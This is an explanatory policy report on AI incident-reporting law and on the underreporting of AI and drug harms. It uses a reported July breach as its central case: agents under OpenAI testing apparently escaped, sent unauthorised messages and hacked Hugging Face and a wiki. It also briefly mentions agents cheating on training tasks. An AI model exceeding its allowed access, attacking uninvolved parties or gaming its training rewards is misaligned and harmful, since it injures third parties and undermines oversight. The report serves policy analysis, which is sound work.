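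New York allows less time to report. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours from when it determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger stops a company from gaining time by delaying its determination. For incidents that pose an imminent risk to life, the limit is 24 hours, as in California. New York also exempts the reports from public disclosure.

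Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists what the amendments removed, including a yearly independent audit and protections for employees who raised safety concerns. An auditor or employee might have noticed an event that a company had wrongly classified as minor. But the amended act lets the state's financial regulator write detailed rules and consider additional reporting requirements, a power that California's emergency office doesn't have, so New York might be able to collect more information without passing another law.

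The table compares the four rules.

| Rule | Who must report | What must have happened | Status | Did the July breach count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Injury, catastrophic harm, or deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | In force since January 1, 2026 | No, according to the state; the deception clause is open to argument |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems on the EU market | One of the harms in the EU definition | Formally applies from August 2, 2026, but most high-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 | No; the duty hadn't begun and covers only high-risk systems |
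| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | One of the harms in the EU definition | Applies since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 | Probably not for the unreleased model; unclear for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models that they develop, deploy or operate in New York | Same as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Not in force; same definition as California |

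US federal law adds few duties to report AI incidents. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states also require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. But a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public if the behaviour hasn't harmed consumers, exposed data or affected investors.

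### How a definition shrinks the count

A rule that requires reports only after realised harm misses most of the warnings, because whether an escaped AI agent injures someone depends partly on luck. If one escape in a hundred injured somebody, there would be a 74 percent chance that the regulator had heard of none of the first 30 escapes (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). Some proposals would therefore extend reporting to near misses.

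California's threshold for catastrophic harm also applies to each incident separately. If the same fault cost 2,000 companies $1 million each in separate incidents, the total would be $2 billion, but none of the losses would qualify. The same is true of a chatbot that harms hundreds of users one at a time. Developers already have little incentive to disclose such scattered harms, and California's incident rule does not increase it.

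**Excluding tests and internal use.** A rule can also leave out models that a company hasn't released. California's law covers internal use. Its incident form asks whether an event involved internal use, and large developers must send the state regular summaries of any assessments of the catastrophic risks from such use. However, an incident must involve extreme harm to count. The EU sets a lower harm threshold, but its duties begin when a model reaches the market, so they mostly exclude internal use. The July breach fell outside both laws, in California because the harm was too small and in the EU most likely because the main model was unreleased.

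Requiring direct causation can exclude many AI harms, because they involve a person's decision. If a doctor accepts an AI system's wrong dose and the patient falls ill, a strict test would attribute the illness to the doctor. The EU's phrase "directly or indirectly" would include the case. California's injury clauses cover events "causing" or resulting in injury, and its definition of catastrophic risk requires the model to contribute materially. That definition also excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in a similar form. Such limits are sensible for assigning blame but suit a warning system less well, because investigators often can't establish the cause until they have compared several reports.

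California lets developers decide which incidents are reportable. Its form requires them to explain why an incident qualifies, but there is no form for incidents they decide don't qualify, so nobody outside the company can review those decisions. The July breach was unusual because its victim had announced it, so officials could discuss whether it met the threshold.

In California, members of the public can also report incidents, but this helps only if they know what happened. By July 16, Hugging Face had found the intruder and reconstructed its actions but still couldn't identify the model responsible, so it could hardly have filed a report about a frontier model.

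### The case for narrow definitions

Broad definitions could swamp an agency with trivial reports. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for responding to demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones and for leaving companies room to experiment, but warns that the law's regular risk summaries could become "bureaucratic sludge that buries insights into true risks". Incident reports could have the same problem. OpenAI's August account describes agents that cheat on their tasks during training, mostly with simple shortcuts, and few officials would want to read about every attempt.

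Even a single attack can be hard to count. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, whose log recorded more than 17,000 events, so an agency could count it as one incident or as thousands. False alarms would raise the count further. If a developer ran agents ten million times and its monitoring wrongly flagged one run in 10,000, a rule requiring it to report every flag would produce 1,000 false reports.

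These are good reasons to ask for only totals of minor events and full accounts of serious ones. They don't justify leaving out an attack on another company, which was neither trivial nor hypothetical. The Reason Foundation wrote that the real test of SB 53 would be the value of the information it produced, but the law produced no incident report about the best-known AI failure of the year.

Security and trade secrets matter here too, but mainly as reasons to restrict who can read a report. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, and attackers could use a report that described such a flaw before anyone had fixed it. California and New York already exempt incident reports from public records requests. Hackers could still break into an agency, but an early report can describe an event without technical details.

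The exclusion for evaluations has a better justification. Testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour so that developers can fix it before release. If they had to file an incident report every time they succeeded, developers would have a reason to make the tests easier. Reporting rules should therefore separate misbehaviour inside a test from effects outside it. It is useful to learn that a model deceives its testers in an exercise about deception, but a model that breaks into an uninvolved company during a test has caused an accident. Küsters notes that aviation's independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations.

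California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and it has already done so by limiting who must report. A company that has never trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has no duty to report incidents, however broadly the state defines them. A wider definition would mostly affect companies that can afford training runs of that size. A few of these may still be fairly small, because the law's $500 million revenue threshold applies to other duties, not to incident reports.

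### OpenAI's request to widen the law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company had fought an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. Eighteen days earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks.

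OpenAI may have had mixed motives. A Business Insider journalist offered the cynical reading that the company could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. A mandatory rule would also bind competitors, and KQED observed in July that other developers' silence didn't prove they had no similar events to report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, teased OpenAI about its record on the bill but welcomed the proposal, because many policymakers still don't realise that a model can be dangerous before its release.

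Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong. By September he was telling Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. The governor's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers could act in time.

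The company's proposed definition is narrow. It would cover conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. It wouldn't require actual harm, and the Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify. The takeover of the German wiki probably wouldn't, because no one has shown that the agents put anything confidential at risk there. It is also doubtful that the definition would cover what OpenAI's team noticed in late May, when the agents were sending unauthorised messages and reaching the internet but hadn't yet broken into Hugging Face.

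## How many AI harms go unreported

Many AI failures that companies have no legal duty to report still become public because journalists, victims or researchers write about them, and several public databases collect these accounts. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI Incident Database, which relies on people to submit news stories and on volunteers to edit them, with a similar monitor run by the OECD. At the time, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218. The two databases find and count incidents differently, and neither total shows how many harms went unrecorded.

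### Six filters between a harm and the record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. The table shows invented pass rates for a fatal crash of an automated car and for a credit-scoring model that unfairly refuses people from certain postcodes. Each rate is a share of the cases that passed the filters above it.

| Filter | What has to happen | Fatal crash | Unfair credit refusal |
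|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | 95% | 40% |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | 90% | 30% |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | 95% | 60% |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | 80% | 20% |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 90% | 30% |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 95% | 90% |
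| All six | | 56% | 0.4% |

If the database listed ten crashes and ten credit refusals, they would represent 18 actual crashes and about 2,600 actual credit refusals. A reader who compared the listed counts would think the two problems were equally common.

Improving a single stage has a limited effect. If the editors found every published report of a credit refusal, instead of 30 percent of them, the share of refusals recorded in the database would rise only from 0.4 to 1.3 percent.

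Nobody has measured what share of AI harms gets reported, but Mengesha and colleagues expect coverage to be best for sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking people with the means to complain. Coverage also depends on a small number of people. In the AI Incident Database, 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, and most contributors submit stories they happen to read.

The OECD's monitor automatically collects news articles and sorts them with language models. It groups articles in four-day windows, so it can count later coverage of the same event, such as news of a lawsuit, as a new incident. A database can therefore count a famous case several times and still miss hundreds of obscure ones.

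### What companies tell investors

Researchers can test disclosure fairly directly by checking whether a company listed on a US stock exchange reported an already public incident to investors in its filings.

For *Whose Risks Count?*, Simeon Allmendinger and colleagues gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used language models to sort both into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security flaws, and checked the results against human coders. In 1,901 cases, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident, so the researchers could see whether it had disclosed that type of risk.

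In half of these cases (950), the company did not disclose the type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. Two November 2024 incidents at Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the method. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet's filings had warned of that type of risk. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent, but the filings had not warned of that type of risk.

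Coverage varied by type of harm. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67 percent of system failures, which include errors, breakdowns and security attacks, but for only 2 percent of social system harms, such as disinformation and the concentration of power.

US securities law probably explains much of this difference, because it requires companies to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important. A crash that leads to a recall can cost shareholders money, but the decline of a country's independent press may never cost Alphabet anything. In a very large company, even a worker's injury may not matter to investors. Amazon had a relevant warning in force for only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to count as important at a company of that size.

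Matching by risk type is also lenient. A general warning that a company's AI might make errors counts as disclosure of every later error, whatever harm it caused. The share of incidents without any such warning fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026, but companies may simply have broadened their warnings after ChatGPT appeared. They reported only 33 of the 1,901 actual incidents (1.7 percent).

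Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, used a stricter test by checking whether company reports mentioned specific incidents. They registered their plan in advance and matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 US-listed companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and special reports for the 12 months after each incident.

| Most specific disclosure in the filings | Incidents | Share |
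|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit or other legal consequence, without clearly identifying the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Incidents that cause large losses seem more likely to appear in filings. One of the four was the failure of Zillow's algorithm-driven business of buying and selling homes, which the company said cost about $304 million to wind down. Another was an accident involving Cruise, General Motors' automated-car company, which led to a restructuring and a $478 million charge. By contrast, companies identified none of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors in their filings.

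The general language was often only loosely relevant, matching the technology or the harm but not both in 194 of the 278 cases. To check their search, Chincholikar and Chawla read the full filings for 40 of the 300 undisclosed incidents and found nothing it had missed.

One study found that half of incidents were undisclosed and the other found 98 percent, but they differ only because the first counted a general warning as disclosure. The shares of incidents that companies specifically reported were close, at 1.7 and 1.3 percent.

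Neither study shows that any company broke the law. Chincholikar and Chawla didn't search press releases, earnings calls or company blogs, where a company may have acknowledged an incident. Both samples contain only incidents that had already reached a public database and involved a listed company. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore had to leave out OpenAI, although the databases link it to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. A failure that only the company noticed couldn't enter either sample, and the size and direction of the resulting bias are unknown.

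### What model documentation leaves out

Model cards and technical reports could cover harms that don't interest investors, because developers write them for users and researchers. Reuel and colleagues found developers' reporting on social impacts sparse. They also scored how much detail release reports and later sources gave on each of seven subjects. A score of 0 meant nothing on the subject, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result, and 3 a result with enough detail to interpret it. Developers' release reports averaged 0.72, while outside evaluations averaged 2.62.

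The way the researchers found their sources exaggerates this gap. They scored developers' reports on all seven subjects and gave a zero for any subject a report left out. But they found outside evaluations by searching for those subjects, so a paper that ignored privacy, for example, was unlikely to turn up in the privacy search. They also accepted only peer-reviewed papers from that search. The scores show that outsiders who study a subject describe it in more detail than developers do, but they don't show that outsiders study most models.

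In fact, outsiders concentrate on popular models, so a little-used model may get no thorough evaluation from anyone.

Changes within a single company are better evidence of selection, because the sampling method can't easily explain them. Google's release report for its 2021 model GLaM scored 3 on environmental impact, while those for its Gemini models scored 0. Meta still scored 3 on environmental impact for Llama 4, but its score on bias fell from 3 for Llama 2 to 1 for Llama 4. One interviewee from a commercial developer said companies avoid environmental reporting because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate.

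Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected 461,181 model cards, the documents that describe AI models, from Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 14 percent had a section on risks, and almost 53,000 of those 64,116 sections still contained the template's default text. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 2,672 cards with original text about risks.

They then used a language model to classify both the risks developers mentioned and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The table compares the two.

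| Category | Share of risks developers mentioned | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 2% |

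The largest shortfall is in malicious use, such as scams using faked videos. Rao and colleagues suggest that developers overlook it because it depends on unpredictable human behaviour. That is plausible, since a developer can test a model for errors in-house but can't easily observe how a fraudster will use it.

However, these figures are shares, and both columns come from selective records. Deepfake scams make good news stories, and if journalists cover them more readily than biased hiring software, the true share of malicious use is below 22 percent and developers neglect it less than the comparison suggests. The comparison also includes copied text, so a passage that hundreds of people reused counts hundreds of times. Many of the cards come from individuals who adapted someone else's model, so they are weak evidence about the largest companies.

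### Estimating the incidents on no list

Ecologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Researchers can apply the same method, called capture-recapture, to two lists of incidents. Suppose one list has 60 incidents, another has 40, and 12 appear on both. The first list then includes 12 of the second list's 40 incidents, or 30 percent. If it also includes 30 percent of all incidents, the total is

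60 ÷ 0.30 = (60 × 40) ÷ 12 = 200.

Together the lists contain 88 different incidents (60 + 40 − 12), so an estimated 112 are on neither.

The estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. With 8 shared incidents it would be 300, and with 16 it would be 150. Researchers can therefore overestimate the total if they don't notice that two differently worded entries describe the same event.

The method also requires that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. News-based lists usually fail this condition, because a widely covered incident is likely to reach both. Suppose there are 200 incidents, but the two editors read the same newspapers and their lists share 30 entries instead of 12. The estimate drops to 80, only 10 more than the 70 different incidents on the lists.

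Harms that never make the news create a larger error. Suppose 1,000 harms occur and newspapers cover 200 of them. If two editors independently pick 60 and 40 of those 200, their lists will share about 12, and the formula will again give 200. That is the number of harms in the news, but only a fifth of all harms. A researcher couldn't detect the missing 800 from the two lists, or by adding a third list drawn from the same newspapers.

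The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, another large collection, both draw primarily on news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably share many sources. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor's incidents are likely only a subset of those worldwide. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* gives a similar warning about the AI Incident Database's totals and adds that figures for past years keep changing as new entries arrive.

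Aviation researchers had to abandon a similar estimate. They had planned to compare a dataset of accident records from several countries with two global archives, to estimate how many accidents all three had missed. As *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) explains, the dataset already included both archives, so any overlap would only have shown that it had copied them. Statistical adjustments for dependence couldn't fix this.

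Capture-recapture might work better for AI with a list from a different kind of source. The OECD plans to add court rulings, decisions by supervisory authorities and reports that people submit directly. Court cases aren't fully independent of the news, since journalists cover lawsuits and coverage can prompt people to sue. But some would involve harms that no newspaper had reported. Developers' internal logs could also help. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for applying capture-recapture to incomplete logs of AI agents, though its data are synthetic.

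### Chatbot conversations about suicide

For harms that are too private or too common to become news stories, researchers can start from usage figures instead of lists of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues tried this for conversations in which a US user sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. They combined three figures:

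1. **People using chatbots.** They estimated that the number of weekly US users rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. **Conversations about suicide.** OpenAI had reported that around 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.
3. **Bad answers.** From OpenAI's published tests, they estimated that ChatGPT responded badly in about 60 percent of such conversations until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

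They applied OpenAI's percentages to all chatbots and estimated about 2.4 million conversations with bad answers in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Their search of the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of the 12, six described individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The others were reports of safety tests or stories about many cases.

Comparing 12 with 4 million shows that an incident database can't measure how often chatbots mishandle these conversations. Dividing the two numbers wouldn't give a reporting rate for chatbot-related suicides, though, because most of the conversations may have had no lasting effect, and a death is much more likely to reach a newspaper than a bad answer.

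The database's trend is also misleading. Matching entries rose sixfold in a year, while the estimated number of bad answers rose by a factor of 1.7. Conversations about suicide rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60 to 33 percent. Total harm grew, but the average conversation probably became safer. An official who saw only the database might wrongly conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

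That conclusion is uncertain. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors in their estimates, they found a 59 percent probability that exposure had risen while harm per conversation had fallen, and a 10 percent probability that both had risen. In the remaining cases, the trend was too weak to classify. OpenAI had also measured its rates of bad answers on deliberately challenging conversations, so applying those rates to every conversation about suicide may overstate the harm.

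The estimate may also be wrong for companion chatbots such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. By May 2026, Google hadn't published a comparable figure for Gemini, the second most widely used chatbot. To estimate the harms missing from the news, the researchers had to rely on a developer's account of its own product, including its judgement of which answers were bad.

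## What drug-safety reporting shows about missing harms

Drug regulators have dealt with missing harms for much longer than AI regulators have. The FDA holds reports of side effects dating back to 1969, and researchers have compared similar collections with medical records to estimate how many cases went unreported. Many of the FDA's reports are spontaneous, which means they exist only because someone suspected a harm and told the agency or the manufacturer. Regulators need these reports because trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. A trial of 3,000 patients has a 74 percent chance of including no case of a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000.

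### One report's path through the US system

If a patient starts taking a new blood pressure drug and enters hospital with liver failure three weeks later, US law doesn't require the patient or the doctor to report it, though either may tell the FDA or the manufacturer. A manufacturer that hears of a case must pass it on as the regulations specify, according to *Assist With Monitoring Safety*, a guide from NCATS, a US government research centre.

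If the doctor writes to the manufacturer, the federal rule in eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires the company to review the case promptly. The company must decide whether the reaction was serious and whether it was unexpected. A reaction is serious if it involved death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or if it might have led to one of these without treatment. It is unexpected if it is missing from the drug's label or is more severe than the label describes. For example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the label mentions only hepatitis.

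This patient's case is serious because of the hospital stay. If the drug's label doesn't mention liver failure, the case is also unexpected, and the company has 15 calendar days to report it. The company must also investigate and send follow-up reports. Companies send most other cases to the FDA in batches, quarterly for the first three years after approval and annually after that. *FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Essentials* (2025) explains that FDA staff may then review the report alongside other data to judge whether the drug caused the event.

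The company therefore judges both seriousness and expectedness, much as an AI developer in California judges whether an incident is reportable. But a wrong judgement does less damage under the drug rule, because the company usually still has to send a case it considers minor, only later, whereas an AI developer that considers an incident minor sends nothing. The drug rule also covers events "whether or not considered drug related", so the company can report a case while denying that its drug caused the event. It must keep its records for ten years, and the FDA can withdraw approval of a drug if the company fails to report.

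None of this prevents a company from deliberately misreporting harms. *Why are there deadly drugs?* describes documented cases in which manufacturers disguised the nature of the reactions they reported.

In March 2026 the FDA began moving its adverse event reports to a single platform. According to the FDA, it had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, and it will now publish them in real time instead of quarterly. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the launch didn't change what companies must submit. The public will see reports sooner, but cases that nobody reports will still be missing.

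### How many side effects go unreported

In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Hazell and Shakir (2006) collected 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for side effects. In the median study, 94 percent of the side effects found this way had not reached a spontaneous reporting system.

In the middle half of the studies, the share of cases that went unreported ranged from 82 to 98 percent. That range makes a large difference to estimates of the true number of cases. One hundred reports represent about 560 cases if 18 percent of cases reach the regulator, but 5,000 if only 2 percent do.

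Even serious drug reactions often went unreported. In general practice, median underreporting was 95 percent for all reactions and 80 percent for the more serious ones. In hospital studies, it was 95 percent for serious reactions.

*Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) compared the number of reports in the FDA's database with the number of events expected from each drug's use and known side effects. For statins, which lower cholesterol, reports covered between 0.01 and 44 percent of the expected events, depending on the drug and the event. For some other drugs the figure exceeded 100 percent, so either the expected number was too low or the database contained duplicates and events that the drug hadn't caused. Because the rates vary so much, multiplying every count by the same factor would give badly wrong estimates for some drugs.

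A legal duty to report doesn't necessarily help. Swiss law requires health professionals to report serious drug reactions, yet the four hospitals studied in *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations* (Weber, Bartel and colleagues, 2026) had been sending about 18 reports a year. The researchers used diagnosis codes to filter about 23,500 admissions, then read 814 patient records before reaching their planned limit of 200 confirmed cases. They estimate that the hospitals admit roughly 500 such cases a year, so the old system caught less than 4 percent of them.

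The search was also quick, taking a median of one minute to screen a record and eight minutes to compile and send a report. The missing cases were already in the hospitals' files, and doctors had usually written down which drug they suspected.

### Why a count isn't a rate

Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, examined the FDA's new platform on the day it opened and found 32.8 million adverse event reports on drugs. Humira, an arthritis drug, had the most, with 662,612. That total can't show how dangerous Humira is compared with other drugs, because the database has no reliable figures on how many people take each one. Lakhan warns that a drug's total also depends on how long it has been on sale and on people's reporting habits. Annual reports rose from 1.2 million in 2014 to almost 2.4 million in 2022, but wider drug use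 and easier reporting could explain much of the increase.

Dividing the number of reports by sales still wouldn't give a true rate, because the share of cases that people report can change quickly. In 2017, for example, New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) found that the national monitoring centre received an average of six reports a month in the five months before any news coverage, and 79 a month while television was running stories about patients who felt worse. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the stories had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month.

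MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a side effect feel it, or blame the drug for a symptom they would have had anyway. Some patients may instead have had real problems for months and learned from television that they could report them. The monthly totals can't separate the two explanations.

Lawsuits can have a similar effect. *Reporting and Public Viewing of Individual Case Safety Reports (ICSRs)*, a set of FDA training slides by De, lists them among the influences on reporting.

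Doctors' attention to a drug can also fade over time. In 1984 the researcher J. C. P. Weber proposed that reports about a new drug peak around the end of its second year on the market and then decline. If he was right, an old drug can look safer than a new one merely because doctors have stopped reporting problems with it. But *Diverging Safety Signals*, which followed three treatments for the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy, found this pattern for only one of them, so an official can't apply a standard correction for a product's age.

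### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug regulators have a partial way around the missing denominator, which is to compare reports with other reports. Suppose the database contains these entries:

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new drug | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Liver failure accounts for 20 of the new drug's 200 reports, or 10 percent, and for 100 of the 10,000 reports about other drugs, or 1 percent. The proportional reporting ratio is the first share divided by the second:

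(20 ÷ 200) ÷ (100 ÷ 10,000) = 10.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed the method with British data in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*. They counted a result as a signal if it had at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the numbers depart from what chance would produce. The invented example meets all three criteria, with a chi-squared value of about 129.

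The ratio's advantage is that underreporting cancels out if doctors report the same share of every side effect, as it does in a ratio of benefits to harms. But publicity about one side effect distorts the ratio. If a news story makes doctors five times as likely to report liver failure, the new drug will have 100 reports of liver failure out of 280, and the ratio will jump to 36 even though the drug is no more dangerous.

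The ratio can also miss a dangerous drug. If a drug caused ten times as many side effects of every kind as other drugs, its ratio for each side effect would still be 1.

A signal means that people report an event unusually often with a drug. This is a good reason to read the reports, but it doesn't show that the drug causes the event or how many patients are at risk. When Evans and colleagues applied their method to 15 new drugs, they found 481 signals, of which 70 percent were already known side effects, 13 percent probably came from the patients' illnesses, and 17 percent needed further investigation.

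In *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) complain that many published studies skip that investigation and present a high ratio as proof of harm. They consider the method most useful for events that are rare but often caused by drugs, such as certain dangerous heart rhythms. It is less suited to common illnesses, because a doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller.

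### The device reports the public couldn't see

A regulator can also receive reports and leave them out of its public records. Under a programme called alternative summary reporting, which began in the late 1990s, the FDA let manufacturers of some medical devices send regular summaries of familiar problems instead of a full report on each one. These summaries didn't appear in MAUDE, the public database of device reports.

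In March 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that companies had used the programme to report at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016. The devices included surgical staplers, which close wounds inside the body. For 2016, the public database contained 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the FDA had almost 10,000 malfunction reports in the non-public one. A surgeon who checked the public database would have seen less than 1 percent of the total. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released data on 5.7 million incidents.

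The programme had a sensible purpose, which was to save officials from reading repeated reports of known faults. But the FDA could have published the stapler totals without reading each report, and surgeons could then have seen how often the devices failed.

### Vioxx

The drug company Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. A trial called VIGOR compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 arthritis patients. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) recount in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* that 0.5 percent of the Vioxx group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of the naproxen group.

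The trial had no placebo group, so the difference could have meant either that Vioxx was causing heart attacks or that naproxen was preventing them. Early interpretations favoured the naproxen explanation. But naproxen would have had to prevent 80 percent of heart attacks to account for the whole difference, which is far more than aspirin does. In September 2004 another trial found more heart attacks and strokes with Vioxx than with a placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug the same month.

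The VIGOR researchers also stopped counting heart problems about a month before they stopped counting stomach problems, the area where Vioxx was expected to do well. The article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* therefore reported 17 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx and 4 among those on naproxen. Three more patients on Vioxx had heart attacks after the earlier date, and including them raises the relative risk from 4.2 to 5.

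All three patients had no known need for protective aspirin, and the article had reported no significant difference in that group. The journal's editors published an expression of concern in December 2005. The article's academic authors replied that they had followed a cut-off set in advance, but such a cut-off can still favour the drug.

Spontaneous reports revealed the link between Vioxx and heart attacks too late to help. Patadia and colleagues examined VigiBase, the World Health Organization's international collection of these reports, and found that the first one linking Vioxx to a heart attack arrived in late 2003. The statistical signal appeared in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had left the market. Of the 2,422 heart attacks in the database, 2,260 had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only afterwards. The signal kept strengthening, and by 2006, when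 hardly anyone could still have been taking the drug, its score was 16 times as high as in 2004.

By the third quarter of 2000, however, European medical records covering about 30 million people already showed heart attacks among patients on Vioxx at 4.5 times the rate among people not taking it. Doctors had recorded the heart attacks as part of their ordinary work, whether or not they suspected the drug.

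That comparison makes the records look somewhat better than they are. Patadia and colleagues knew which drug and which illness to look for, and their method didn't adjust for other differences between patients. They also estimate that getting access to the data could have delayed the discovery by six months to a year. Even so, a warning in 2001 would have come three years before the withdrawal.

### What Sentinel found and missed

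The Vioxx case prompted a wider debate about how to monitor drugs after approval. In 2008 the FDA created Sentinel, an active surveillance system that searches existing insurance and medical records rather than relying on submitted reports. Insurers and health systems keep their own data, run the FDA's queries on them and return summary results. By 2016 the system covered 178 million people.

An early test involved dabigatran, a blood thinner that reached the US market in 2010. The FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. Dabigatran might have been more dangerous than warfarin, the older treatment, or doctors might have been watching the new drug closely while no longer reporting bleeding from warfarin, a risk they had known about for decades. Sentinel's pilot programme could count patients on each drug. Results the FDA published in 2013 showed 1.6 cases of gastrointestinal bleeding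 per 100,000 days of treatment with dabigatran and 3.5 with warfarin.

This answer was partly wrong. Using a denominator had exposed the weakness of the spontaneous reports, but the quick analysis hadn't properly adjusted for differences between the two groups of patients. When the FDA did so in a study of more than 134,000 older Medicare patients, it found that dabigatran caused less bleeding in the brain than warfarin but about 28 percent more major gastrointestinal bleeding.

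Sentinel is also poor at detecting harms that don't lead to medical treatment. Frightening thoughts that a patient never mentions to a doctor, for example, won't appear in insurance records. Patients and parents had long reported suicidal thoughts and other psychiatric problems with montelukast, an asthma drug. A Sentinel study found no higher risk than with inhaled steroids. The FDA nevertheless gave the drug its strongest warning in 2020, partly because of the individual reports and the study's limitations.

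### AI medical devices

The FDA's reporting system already covers medical devices that contain AI, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 of these devices and found 489 adverse event reports: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. All the reports concerned only 36 of the devices.

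The other 655 may have worked well, or they may have failed without anyone noticing. Unlike a broken pump, which sets off an alarm, a program that overlooks a tumour produces a normal-looking result. A doctor who finds the tumour a year later may have no obvious reason to check the software's earlier result.

In the documents that accompanied the devices, manufacturers reported no safety assessment for 72 percent of the devices and no bias assessment for 91 percent.

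Researchers also have trouble recognising AI errors among the reports that do arrive. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* had to search MAUDE by manufacturer and product name. The standard codes for device problems put AI systems in the same top-level category as ordinary software, so a faulty diagnosis and a frozen screen could both end up there. AI products also change after approval, so a useful report needs to give the version. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 45 percent of radiology AI devices had received software updates.

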